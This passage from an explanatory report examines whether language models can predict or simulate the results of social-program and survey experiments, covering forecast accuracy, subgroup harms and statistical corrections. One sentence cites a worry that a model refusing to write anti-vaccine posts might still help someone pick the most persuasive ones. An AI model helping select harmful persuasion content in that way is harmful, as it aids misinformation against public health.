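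A model can also forecast well even if it seldom predicts a negative effect. When most programs help a little and the model knows little about each, its best single guess will usually be a small benefit, even for many programs that turn out to do harm. Evaluators can then judge its skill by whether it gave those programs a higher probability of harm than the others.

### How far the results apply to social programs

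Many of the 21 papers whose results Astra forecast do not test social programs. They include experiments on opinions about breaking up big companies, pay for online workers and drafting patents. About six test something close to a social program, such as AI tutoring, savings in Kenya or limits on buying sugary drinks with food stamps, and they account for 41 of the 862 questions.

Two other papers supply 594 of the questions. In one, researchers offered Brazilians newspaper subscriptions, and in the other, they tested whether nursing homes discriminate when people ask about a place. These two papers do not dominate the mean squared error, because every paper has equal weight, but both plans contained pilot findings. The nursing-home plan reported differences by race of 11 to 20 percentage points, a strong hint of what the full study would find. Leaving out every paper with pilot findings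 raises Astra's mean squared error only from 0.021 to 0.023, and using the average of the other papers as the forecast still does worse, at 0.038.

Well-documented trials may be easier to forecast than the proposals officials usually see. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate for trials with longer plans, though this varied between models and types of plan. A detailed plan specifies whom researchers will measure, how and when. It may also reveal what the researchers expect, because they often calculate how many participants they need to detect an effect of a given size. An official with a two-page proposal can't give the model these details. Vivalt suggests that fuller descriptions could improve forecasts, but the trials with longer plans may simply have been more predictable.

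The questions also depend on what researchers chose to report. If a paper left out an outcome listed in its plan, there was no result to compare with the forecast. Random assignment may reduce selective reporting, as Vivalt points out, but researchers can still choose not to publish an embarrassing side effect.

A model might also predict results without considering the program much. Test scores a year later, for example, usually change little whatever a school tries. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tests for this problem in 7,207 registered medical trials by hiding the treatment from the model. The largest language model could still predict a good deal from the outcome being measured and the rules on who could take part. It also used the treatment, since its predictions were worse when it was given the wrong drug than when it was given none. Knowing the drug improved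 two smaller models' predictions by a barely detectable amount. If Astra's forecasts of Vivalt's trials were just as accurate with the program hidden, an official could not rely on Astra to choose between two programs with the same goal.

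## Simulating the people in a trial

Vivalt's models predicted an effect as a single number. A simulation instead compares how synthetic participants answer with the program and without it. These participants cost very little, so an official could try 20 versions of a reminder letter before mailing any.

To simulate a trial of a payment for getting vaccinated, a researcher starts with a list of profiles, ideally those of the trial's real participants. The prompt for each person describes the setting, the person's age, job and questionnaire answers, and either the payment or the control condition. It ends with the question of whether this person got vaccinated. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so the researcher can compare "yes" with "no" and record, say, a 70% chance of vaccination. If the chances average 62% with the payment and 58% without it, the simulated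 effect is 4 percentage points.

A researcher can put the same synthetic person in both groups, which no real trial can do. This can reveal the effect on each individual only if the model is right about how such a person would react.

### Accuracy in survey experiments

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, each participant reads one of several texts, chosen at random, and then answers questions. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people.

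*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, reports a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results, where 1 would mean that they lie on a straight line. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so the model was not just recalling results.

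In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out that the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones. GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still contain errors that matter to an official. The correlation is a perfect 1 even if every prediction is twice the real effect, or if every prediction is too high by the same amount. Suppose four programs change an outcome by −2, 0, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 1, 3, 5 and 7. The model ranks the programs perfectly, but it predicts a benefit from the harmful one.

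Ashokkumar and colleagues did study one kind of harm, testing whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley worries about misuse, because a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most effective ones. The same skill could be useful to a policy advisor, but harm is easier to predict from a post that openly argues against vaccination than from the description of a program like Scared Straight, which gives only reasons to expect a benefit.

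GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results of 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many treatments, than with those of the 70 survey experiments. Across the megastudies' 606 effects, the correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. An official choosing among rival letters or messages faces a problem more like a megastudy.

Simulations also seem to be worse at showing when an effect changes than at finding the effect itself. *The AI interviewer* summarizes work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A program that helps most teenagers but harms those who are already struggling involves an interaction, so a simulation could reproduce the average benefit while missing the harm.

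GPT-4o also did well on three experiments about foreign policy decisions. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who decided alone, discussed the problem as equals, or advised a leader. The simulations matched the direction and significance of the human results in all three experiments with individuals, and the direction in five of six comparisons with groups. But the human results were published in 2022 and concern well-known biases, such as taking more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, so GPT-4o's training data probably covered them.

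A simulation can look better than it is when it is tested on material the model has seen before. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and asked people and models to rate them. The models' ratings matched people's less closely than they had with the original wording, though the drop varied between models. The study tested ratings, not treatment effects, but an official with a new program is also asking about something the model has not seen before.

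### Two vaccination trials

The two field experiments in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* are a harder test because their outcome is vaccination, as recorded by officials. In Sweden, the experiment randomly assigned 8,286 adults to a control group or one of five treatments, including a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated. In Ghana, each village saw one of four short videos. Two offered money for vaccination (about $3 in one and $10 in the other), one gave a health message, and one was a placebo. The Ghana analysis covers 3,075 people in 234 villages.

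Batistoni and colleagues simulated both trials with GPT-4o and four smaller models whose weights anyone can download. They used 20% of each trial as a pilot to train the smaller models and tested all the forecasts on another 60%. The table shows the typical error of each kind of forecast in percentage points, calculated so that large errors count more. The ranges cover the four smaller models.

| Forecast | Sweden, five effects | Ghana, three effects |
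|---|---|---|
| Smaller models as released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| GPT-4o as released | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Smaller models trained on related studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Smaller models trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Smaller models trained on related studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| The pilot's own results, without a model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| "No effect" every time | 2.3 | 10.2 |

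The related studies were eight vaccination experiments and six surveys, with 87,680 records in total. After training on them, the four models estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The real effect in the test sample was 4.7. An official could have concluded from one model that the payment would greatly help the vaccination campaign, and from another that it would backfire. Choosing the larger models would not have helped, since the two largest gave the highest and lowest estimates.

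These models reacted far too strongly to the description of the treatment. For three of the four, its wording accounted for 61–72% of the variation in their predictions, while the treatments accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in whether real people got vaccinated. The related studies contained little evidence that could have corrected this. Only two of their cash incentives came with data on actual behavior. One had raised vaccination by one percentage point, and a labeling mistake made the other appear to have lowered it. A larger and cleaner collection of trials might give better results.

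Training on the pilot made the forecasts much less erratic, but mainly because the models copied the pilot. In the Swedish pilot, vaccination was 1.6 points higher with the payment, and the models trained on that pilot predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points, well short of 4.7. In Ghana, the pilot had only ten or eleven villages per group, and chance differences between villages made the $10 payment look harmful. Its estimated effect was −6.9 points in the pilot and +11.2 in the test sample. Two of the four models trained on this pilot predicted that the payment would reduce vaccination. The prompts named each person's village, and the models had mostly learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates, which did little to help them predict vaccination elsewhere.

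The trials are too imprecise to show whether the models trained on the pilot had any skill. By chance alone, even a forecaster who knew the true effects could have had a typical error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. When Batistoni and colleagues add another fifth of the Ghanaian trial to the test sample, the estimated effect of the $10 payment falls from 11 points to about zero. With so much noise, forecasting "no effect" every time does about as well as most of the trained models, so their small errors are not evidence that they learned anything about the treatments. In Sweden, however, the models trained only on related studies made errors too large for chance to explain.

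Two of the better forecasts may reflect recall of the published results. GPT-4o put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which is closer to the published estimate for the whole trial than to the 4.7 points in the test sample. Qwen3 32B had the smallest errors in Ghana. Their developers trained both models after the trials had been published, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. But a model does not always reproduce results that are in its training data. OLMo 2, another of the models, did not reproduce the results of the Swedish paper, which is in its public training data.

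The smaller models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers turned off the reasoning mode in the models that had one. All the models, including GPT-4o, were much weaker than those Vivalt tested. Stronger models might react more sensibly to a cash payment, but no model can determine from a small pilot alone how much of its result is due to chance.

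### Realistic answers and wrong effects

An official checking a simulation will probably compare its answers with a real survey, because surveys are much easier to find than trials of the same program. Synthetic samples often fail even this check. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", models that imitate particular individuals, did not yet reproduce those individuals' views.

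Passing the check would not be enough either. In the following invented example, a payment raises the vaccination rate from 60% to 65%:

| | Without payment | With payment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Model A | 62% | 62% | 0 points |
| Model B | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

Model A's rates are within 3 points of the real ones, but it misses the effect completely. Model B's rates are off by the same 20 points in both groups, but it gets the effect exactly right. The effect is the difference between the two groups' rates, so the shared error cancels out.

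Checking the predictions for each person is a weak test of whether a model can predict a payment's effect. Suppose that 75% of the people who are offered the payment get vaccinated, and a model gives each of them a 70% chance because it ignores the payment. Its average squared error is 0.19. Giving each of them the correct 75% chance would reduce the error to 0.1875, an improvement of just over 1%. Whether a given person gets vaccinated depends mostly on other things, so a model can predict individuals fairly well without accounting for the payment. In Sweden, all four models trained only on the pilot predicted individuals better than a forecast that used each group's vaccination rate, yet their predicted effects were no more accurate than a prediction of no effect.

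In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested how often simulated answers that resemble those of real people, a quality they call statistical realism, also give accurate treatment effects. They had three models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing climate beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental action. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' answers were wrong by an average of 24 to 26 points per person. That looked almost as good as two simple statistical formulas fitted to human data, which were wrong by 23 to 24 points. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were wrong by about 9 points on average, twice as much as the formulas' estimates.

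The formulas had an advantage because they were trained on human answers from the same kind of data. But that doesn't explain why the models predicted people's answers nearly as well as the formulas did, yet predicted effects much less accurately. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting answers and errors in predicting effects was only 0.10.

Making a simulation more realistic can make its predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose a prompt using only the control group, as an official would have to do before a trial. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that showed the model responses from similar people. That prompt increased the errors in the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on environmental action rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which told the models to reason from a person's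 values to their beliefs and sense of obligation, reduced the errors in eight of the nine combinations, but an official choosing by realism would not have picked it.

Action was the hardest outcome to simulate, apparently because the models' synthetic participants act on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. The correlation between climate belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's synthetic ones, and it rose to 0.75 with the prompt about values. Even so, that prompt gave the most accurate simulated effects overall.

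Li and Ji also rewrote some of the messages to test whether the predictions would change accordingly. When they reversed a message about the scientific consensus on climate change so that it argued the other way, its predicted effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as it should. The predicted effect on action fell by only 1.3 points, and removing the persuasive content instead raised it by 3.5 points. If predictions about behavior barely change when a message's argument is reversed, they are unlikely to show when a message will backfire.

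The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and cheap, and newer ones may make smaller errors. But the problem with the check does not depend on the model, because the difference between two groups can be wrong even when each group looks realistic.

### Why some simulations do so much better

Ashokkumar and colleagues found strong correlations, while the models' predictions for the Swedish trial ranged from a payment raising vaccination by 45 points to lowering it by 5. This difference is partly due to what the studies measured. In a survey experiment, the treatment is usually a text and the outcome is an answer given minutes later. A language model reads the same text and produces an answer, which is very close to what it was trained to do. Getting vaccinated takes time and a trip to a clinic. A model used to predict whether someone got vaccinated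 may really be predicting whether that person would say they intended to.

Most social programs are even less like a survey experiment. The boys in the Cambridge-Somerville study spent years with a counselor rather than reading a paragraph about one. Most were later grateful for the program, though it had no measurable effect on crime. A model trained on what people say about such programs could easily predict the gratitude but not the lack of effect.

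A correlation across many experiments is also a poor guide to a single decision. Suppose the real effects in a large archive have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each simulated effect equals the real one plus a random error. If the correlation between simulated and real effects is 0.85, the errors have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. If the same simulation is then used to compare programs whose real effects have a standard deviation of only 2 points, about the same as the five effects in Sweden, the errors are as large as before but the correlation falls to 0.54. For a program that really adds 2 points, the simulation would predict harm about one time in four.

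This may be one reason the correlations were lower in the megastudies, where many treatments pursue the same goal and their effects can be similar. It also means a simulation can be good enough for one task and not for another. A researcher with 50 draft messages could use it to pick ten for a real trial, since a few bad picks would do little harm. It would not be good enough for an official deciding whether to adopt one program, because a single error could make the whole decision wrong.

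A high score for predicting the direction of effects can also be misleading. As released, the four smaller models predicted the right direction for the Swedish treatments in 17 of 20 comparisons, or 85%. But four of the five real effects were positive, so a model that always predicted a benefit would have scored 80%.

The choice of model also affects accuracy, but it can't explain all the variation. GPT-4o was fairly accurate in Sweden, perhaps partly through recall, but it predicted that both cash payments in Ghana would reduce vaccination. In the test sample, vaccination was 13 points higher with the $3 payment and 11 points higher with the $10 payment.

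### Correcting a simulation with real outcomes

Once a trial is under way, researchers can measure a model's errors and correct for them. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining real outcomes for some people with predictions for many more.

Suppose a city offers a payment to 1,600 people but can afford to check the medical records of only 400, chosen at random. Of these 400, 60% got vaccinated. A model had predicted 68% for them and 70% for the other 1,200. Its prediction was 8 points too high for the people the city checked, so the city subtracts 8 points from the prediction for the other 1,200 and gets 62%. The 400 seem to have been slightly less willing to get vaccinated than the rest, which is why the city raises its estimate from 60% to 62%. It does the same for a control group, and the difference between the two corrected rates is the estimated effect.

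The model's 8-point error doesn't affect the result, so its predictions only have to show who is more likely to get vaccinated, not be right on average. Researchers also choose how much weight to give the adjustment. If the predictions are useless, that weight falls to about zero, leaving the ordinary estimate.

The gain depends on the correlation between predictions and outcomes, after taking account of any information that the trial's analysis already uses. If r is that correlation and s is the share of people whose outcomes nobody has checked, the city's sample becomes as informative as one 1/(1 − s × r²) times as large. In the example, s is 1,200 out of 1,600, or 0.75:

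| Correlation | Gain in effective sample size | Equivalent number of extra people checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 12 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 55 |
| 0.6 | 37% | 148 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 369 |

In the Swedish trial, where the researchers treated the same share of outcomes as unknown, this formula predicted the gains almost exactly. They ranged from nothing to 15%, and a 15% gain was equivalent to adding about 250 participants. The gains depended heavily on using the model's probabilities. When the researchers replaced each probability with a simulated "yes" or "no", the kind of answer people usually imagine a synthetic participant giving, the average gain for models trained only on the pilot fell from 10% to 2%.

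A language model may not be necessary. The Swedish questionnaire had four questions about attitudes to vaccination, and a standard regression using the answers achieved gains of 9–15%. In Ghana, where the profiles contained little that could predict vaccination, no gain was distinguishable from zero. Changing the trial's design would have helped far more. Checking the same number of people spread across 134 villages, instead of concentrated in 45, would have been worth as much as checking 2.7 times as many people in whole villages.

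Language models have a clearer advantage when the useful information is in written text, which a regression can't use directly. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) uses a related method that adds a model's prediction to the data on each participant. One example is a trial of whether free access to scientific papers raises their citations. GPT-4o-mini read the abstracts of two papers and judged which would be cited more. In the best case, this improved precision as much as increasing the sample by nearly 50%. Trials of social programs might benefit similarly from teachers' notes or interviews, though Lowe and colleagues did not test this.

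A model's direct answers can be of little use. In another example, the researchers first asked GPT-4o-mini whether each of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C., would be arrested again within four years, and it predicted that none would. Asking which of two defendants was more likely to reoffend gave useful information, because the model then had to tell people apart.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, also recommend predictions as a supplement to human participants and consider simulations unreliable as a replacement. They provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between collecting human data and generating predictions. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved an estimate from a human sample in which certain groups were overrepresented.

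These gains would help an official worried about harm only a little. A trial as precise as those in the earlier education example has about a 24% chance of detecting a true effect of −0.1 SD. A 15% gain in effective sample size would raise that chance to 27%, and a 50% gain would raise it to 33%. The city would have to run the trial to get either gain.

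## Effects that differ between people, places and times

Most of the effects discussed so far are averages. A program with a good average effect can still harm a large minority, and a program that helped in one city can do harm in another because different people live there. An advisor could predict these averages correctly and still miss both kinds of harm.

### Average, subgroup and individual effects

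Suppose a tutoring program raises test scores by 0.15 SD for 70% of children and lowers them by 0.20 SD for the other 30%, perhaps because it takes them out of lessons that suited them better. The average effect is 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.20, or +0.045 SD. That is close to the 0.06 SD average in the education trials, and an official who saw only the average could not tell that scores fell for three children in ten.

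A program's average effect is the average among everyone it is meant for. A subgroup effect is the average among people who share some characteristic, such as children who began the year behind in reading. An individual effect is the effect on one person, which no trial can measure directly. Effects that differ between people, places or times are called heterogeneous.

A trial can reveal the harm in this example if the harmed children share a trait that researchers recorded. If they are the strongest readers, comparing results by earlier reading score will show it. But if they are the children who hate being taken out of class, and nobody asked about that, they will be spread across every recorded group, and each group may show an average benefit.

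### What a perfect trial cannot reveal

Suppose a job program raises the share of people who find work from 50% to 60%, in a trial so large that chance plays no part. Some people would find work with or without the program, and others would not find work either way. The program helps people who would find work only with it and harms people who would find work only without it. The trial shows that the share helped exceeds the share harmed by 10 percentage points, but it does not show how large either share is.

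Possibly the program harms nobody, helps 10% and makes no difference to the rest. To find the largest possible share harmed, note that every harmed person would have found work without the program, which only 50% do. Every harmed person also fails to find work with the program, which only 40% do. The share harmed therefore cannot exceed 40%. Both extremes fit the trial's results exactly:

| | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
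|---|---|---|
| Finds work either way | 50% | 10% |
| Finds work in neither case | 40% | 0% |
| Finds work only with the program | 10% | 50% |
| Finds work only without the program | 0% | 40% |
| Total finding work without the program | 50% | 50% |
| Total finding work with the program | 60% | 60% |

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that no analysis of such data can give tighter limits without further information about the participants. Recorded characteristics, such as age, can narrow the limits. Suppose half the participants are young and half are older, and the program raises employment from 50% to 80% among the young but lowers it from 50% to 40% among the older participants. The overall figures are still 50% and 60%, but the program must harm at least 10% of the older participants, which is 5% of everyone. It can harm at most 20% of the young and 50% of the older participants,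 which is 35% of everyone. The range therefore narrows from 0–40% to 5–35%.

Kallus used this method on a French trial of counseling for unemployed people that measured whether they found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselors had a slightly positive average effect, so an official might have approved the switch, especially if it saved money. The averages alone were consistent with nobody losing. But when Kallus took account of the jobseekers' recorded characteristics, the lower limit on the share who lose rose above zero, even after allowing for chance. This means that some people who would have found work with a private counselor would not have found it with a public one. The characteristics were not very informative, though, and the method cannot identify which individuals lose.

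Some of this harm is bad luck. A jobseeker who would have met an employer by chance, but was at a counseling session instead, counts as harmed, though nobody could have foreseen it. An official can do much more about harm to a recognizable group.

An AI policy advisor that predicts "15% of participants will be worse off" is therefore relying on assumptions that even a perfect trial could not fully check. The same is true if the figure comes from a simulation. The advisor can honestly give the range of possible percentages, along with any recorded groups in which the average effect is negative.

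### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity in five large cities. About 4,600 families living in public housing in very poor areas took part. A lottery decided which families were offered vouchers to help them rent elsewhere, and some vouchers were valid only in neighborhoods with little poverty.

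Researchers who followed the families found that the offer improved adults' health and satisfaction with life. But repeated studies up to 2011 found no effect on the earnings or employment of adults and older youth. An advisor summarizing this evidence in 2011 would probably have said that moving poor families to better neighborhoods does not raise their incomes.

Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, looked instead at the children who were young when their families moved. Those who moved to a low-poverty area before they turned 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group, and the gain was larger for those who moved at a younger age. Chetty and colleagues found slightly negative effects for those who moved as adolescents, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives.

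Earlier researchers could not have found this result because the children were still too young. A child who moved at age six in 1996 was 15 in 2005 and turned 24 in 2014. The null results were sound for the people and years they covered, but a short summary would have presented them as findings about the whole program, which would have been misleading.

There are two reasons to take the difference by age seriously, even though researchers who split a sample after seeing disappointing results may be picking out a chance pattern. First, Chetty and Hendren had already found signs, in a separate, non-experimental study of families who moved, that each year of childhood in a better area improves later outcomes, and that finding prompted them to return to the experiment. Second, the gains shrink steadily with age instead of appearing in one unexpected group. The losses among adolescents are small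 and imprecisely measured, however, so the evidence that moving helps young children is much stronger than the evidence that it harms teenagers.

It is also hard to tell why age matters. A child who moves at five spends more years in the new neighborhood than one who moves at 14, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of age at the move from the effect of length of stay. Chetty and colleagues favor length of stay as the explanation and conclude that vouchers for families with young children could eventually more than pay for themselves. That conclusion is less helpful for advising a mother who has both a toddler and a 15-year-old.

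### From one place to another

A program's average effect can differ between places simply because the people are different. Suppose a second city adopts the tutoring program described above, but only 30% of its children are the kind who gain and 70% are the kind who lose. The average effect there is 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.20, or −0.095 SD. The program affects each kind of child as it did before, but its average effect has changed from a small benefit to a harm. The average is negative wherever fewer than 57% of children are the kind who gain.

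If researchers know which children gain, they can predict this reversal by reweighting, or weighting each subgroup's effect by its share of the children in the new city. Reweighting fails if the program affects the same kind of child differently there. For example, a housing voucher will achieve little in a city where no landlord in a better area accepts it. A program's effect also depends on the alternatives to it, which vary between places. In Tennessee, some of the children without a pre-kindergarten place went to other preschools.

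*How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) uses 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development program to measure how well results carry over. These are the older trials mentioned earlier, in which predicting a study's result from the average of the program's other studies gave a median error of 0.093 SD. The median makes the predictions look better than they were. Some were far off, which raised the average error to 0.170 SD, while the average effect in these data is only about 0.1 SD.

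Part of that error comes from chance in the individual studies, so the error overstates how much the true effects differ. But Vivalt also found in 2020 that programs run by governments had systematically smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after she accounted for the size of the study. An official who reads about a charity's successful trial should expect a smaller effect from a government version.

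A precise average can hide harm in some places. Suppose 20 trials in different places each have a standard error of 0.05 SD, and their combined estimate is 0.10 SD. If the true effects follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.10 SD between places, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.05 to 0.15, and someone summarizing the trials would conclude that the program clearly works. But that interval describes only the average effect. If an official ran the program in a new place drawn from the same bell curve, it would do harm about one time in six.

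### Why subgroup findings are often noise

Looking for harm in subgroups easily produces false results. If a trial reports on 20 separate groups and the program has no effect on anyone, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will show a statistically significant effect, and a 40% chance that at least one will appear to show statistically significant harm.

Real differences are also hard to detect. Suppose a trial of individuals measures the average effect with a standard error of 0.08 SD. If researchers split the participants into two equal halves, the standard error is 0.11 SD for the effect in each half and 0.16 SD for the difference between them. That difference would have to be at least 0.31 SD to be statistically significant. Measuring it as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many people. In the tutoring example, even researchers who knew which 30% of children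 to look at would find significant harm among them in only 28% of trials this size.

Pre-registration reduces false results by limiting how many groups researchers test. If they name two groups in advance instead of testing 20 afterwards, the chance of a false finding of significant harm falls from 40% to 5%. They should also test whether the effects in the two groups differ, because a benefit that is significant for girls but not for boys does not show that the program works better for girls.

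Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each subgroup's estimate toward the overall average, with the least precise estimates pulled most. Suppose a program's average effect is 0.05 SD, the true effects in different subgroups have a spread of 0.07 SD, and one subgroup's estimate is −0.20 SD with a standard error of 0.15. That estimate is 0.25 SD below the average and gets a weight of 0.07² / (0.07² + 0.15²), or 0.18, so the shrunken estimate is 0.05 − 0.18 × 0.25, or about 0.005 SD.

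Shrinking the alarming estimate brings it almost exactly to zero, but the official still has reason to worry. If effects follow a bell curve, the trial raised the chance that the program harms this subgroup from 24% to 47%. If the same original estimate had come from nine times as many people, it would shrink to −0.12 SD and the chance of harm would exceed 99%.

Shrinkage can hide harm to minorities, because small groups have the least precise estimates and the method pulls those closest to the overall average. The result also depends on how much the analyst assumes that effects vary. An advisor that uses shrinkage should therefore also report the original estimate and this assumption.

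When researchers don't know which groups a program affects differently, they can use a computer to search for them. One method, a causal forest, splits a random part of the sample by a recorded characteristic, such as age, choosing the split that makes the effects on the two sides differ most. It keeps splitting each side in the same way until the groups are small. It then estimates the effect in each group from people it did not use to choose the splits, so that chance patterns that influenced the splits don't bias the estimates. It repeats this thousands of times on different parts of the sample and averages the results to predict the effect for each kind of person.

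A causal forest needs a large trial, and it can only find differences linked to something researchers recorded. Its prediction for a 40-year-old with two children is still an average over similar people. Other methods make it clearer what the data can't show. The Bayesian credible subgroups approach, cited in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), identifies the people who very probably benefit and those who very probably don't, and classes the rest as undecided.

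### Whether AI can predict who gains and who loses

There is little evidence so far that language models can predict differences in a program's effects that trials are too small to detect. They might be able to, because they are trained on text about far more programs and places than any one trial covers.

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) reviews 27 studies that compared models' answers with people's, 19 of which looked at differences between groups. It also reports that in Cui and colleagues' psychology experiments, all three models tested reproduced fewer interactions (46–63%) than main effects (73–81%). Interactions are harder to measure in people too, so some of the models' apparent failures may be due to errors in the original experiments.

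Zhu and colleagues' foreign policy simulations provide little evidence that GPT-4o can predict how a treatment's effect differs between people. Zhu and colleagues made 108 comparisons of whether a treatment's effect depended on some characteristic of the participants, and GPT-4o agreed with the human data in 91 of them. In all 91, neither the people nor the model showed a significant difference, so GPT-4o did not correctly predict any real differences. A model that always answered "no difference" would have agreed with the human data at least as often. The test was also a poor one, because other research suggests that effects in experiments like these vary little between people. If there were no real differences, chance alone would produce about ten disagreements, and there were 17.

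Bickley reports that GPT-4 was about equally accurate for different demographic groups in the 70 American survey experiments, but findings like this have a similar problem. If a message has nearly the same effect on everyone, a model can be accurate for every group even if it can't predict how groups differ. To show that it can, it has to predict the gap between groups in cases where there is one.

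Vivalt's forecasting questions included effects on subgroups and at different dates, but she does not report accuracy on them separately. Her main analysis left out 60 questions about how effects change with a numerical characteristic, and adding them back hardly changed the overall error. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts on those questions were accurate, because forecasts on 60 questions among more than 1,500 could be badly wrong without changing the overall error much.

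Correcting a model's overall average does not correct its estimates for subgroups. In an example from Hou and Wang, 30% of one group and 70% of another group of equal size agree with a statement, while a model predicts 50% for both. The model gets the overall average exactly right but misses the 40-point difference between the groups. In another example, a simulation includes too many people from one group and also overestimates agreement in both groups. These errors nearly cancel, giving an overall figure of 52% when the true figure is 50%. When the researcher corrects the mix of people, the figure rises to 60%. An official who checked only the overall figure would conclude that the more representative sample was worse.

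Models also make larger errors about countries that appear less often in their training data. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, had four models use survey data to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries on a ten-point scale. The models were wrong by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. The models' errors were larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use.

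The models had information on each person's country, but it made little difference to their predictions. After adjusting for income, health and similar factors, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that average life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it, depending on the country. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, which the predictions did not reflect. Extra income was also associated with a larger rise in satisfaction in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same rise everywhere. An AI advisor that made this error might undervalue cash payments in the places where they matter most, though the survey shows only a correlation between income and satisfaction, not the effect of a payment.

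The researchers invented facts to find out how the models fill such gaps. For example, they told the models that hearing unicorn voices goes with high life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion with low satisfaction, or the reverse, then asked about situations worded to fall between the two. Three of the four models gave in-between answers, which is a reasonable guess with nothing else to go on. The experiment therefore does not prove that the models reason badly, but it does suggest that a model might predict the effect of an unfamiliar program from the result of one with a similar description. This could mislead it, because Scared Straight and a good careers visit to a prison workshop could be described in much the same words.

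When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given findings from underrepresented countries, its errors fell considerably but did not disappear. All four models are now old. The study also measured how satisfied people are, not how a program changes their satisfaction, and a model can predict one well and the other badly, as the previous section explained.

Li and Ji did measure effects in their climate experiment in 62 countries, and they found a different pattern. Predicted effects were not consistently more accurate for richer countries. Better prompts made the simulated answers more realistic mainly in richer, better-connected countries, but did not improve the accuracy of the predicted effects more there than elsewhere.

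Accuracy still depended on the country. Differences between countries accounted for about 1% of the variation in errors when predicting people's answers, but 12–16% when predicting effects. Some of this is probably noise in the human results, since the experiment averaged only about 80 people per treatment in each country. Either way, an official in Kenya cannot assume that a model tested in the United States will be equally accurate in Kenya, or know in advance whether it will do better or worse.

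No single correction would fix these errors. The models in the well-being study made countries look too similar, while the synthetic respondents that the Pew Research Center examined made demographic groups look too different. Widening every gap would help with the first problem but worsen the second. Hou and Wang recommend deciding beforehand how large an error is acceptable, then checking each group against human data from that group, but such data are often missing for small minorities.

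A model may be more useful for planning a trial than for replacing one. It could read interviews, complaints and earlier evaluations and suggest a few groups that might do badly, so that researchers can recruit enough people from each and name the groups in the trial plan. Researchers could also easily test the model's skill at this by checking, over many trials, whether the groups it picks do worse than groups picked at random.

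### What an advisor should report

An advisor's answer should say whom the effect applies to, what the program was compared with, where and over what period researchers tested it, and which groups have no data. For Moving to Opportunity, the answer might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| For whom? | Children who were young when they moved gained; adolescents may have lost slightly; adults' earnings did not change measurably |
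| Compared with what? | Receiving no voucher from the experiment |
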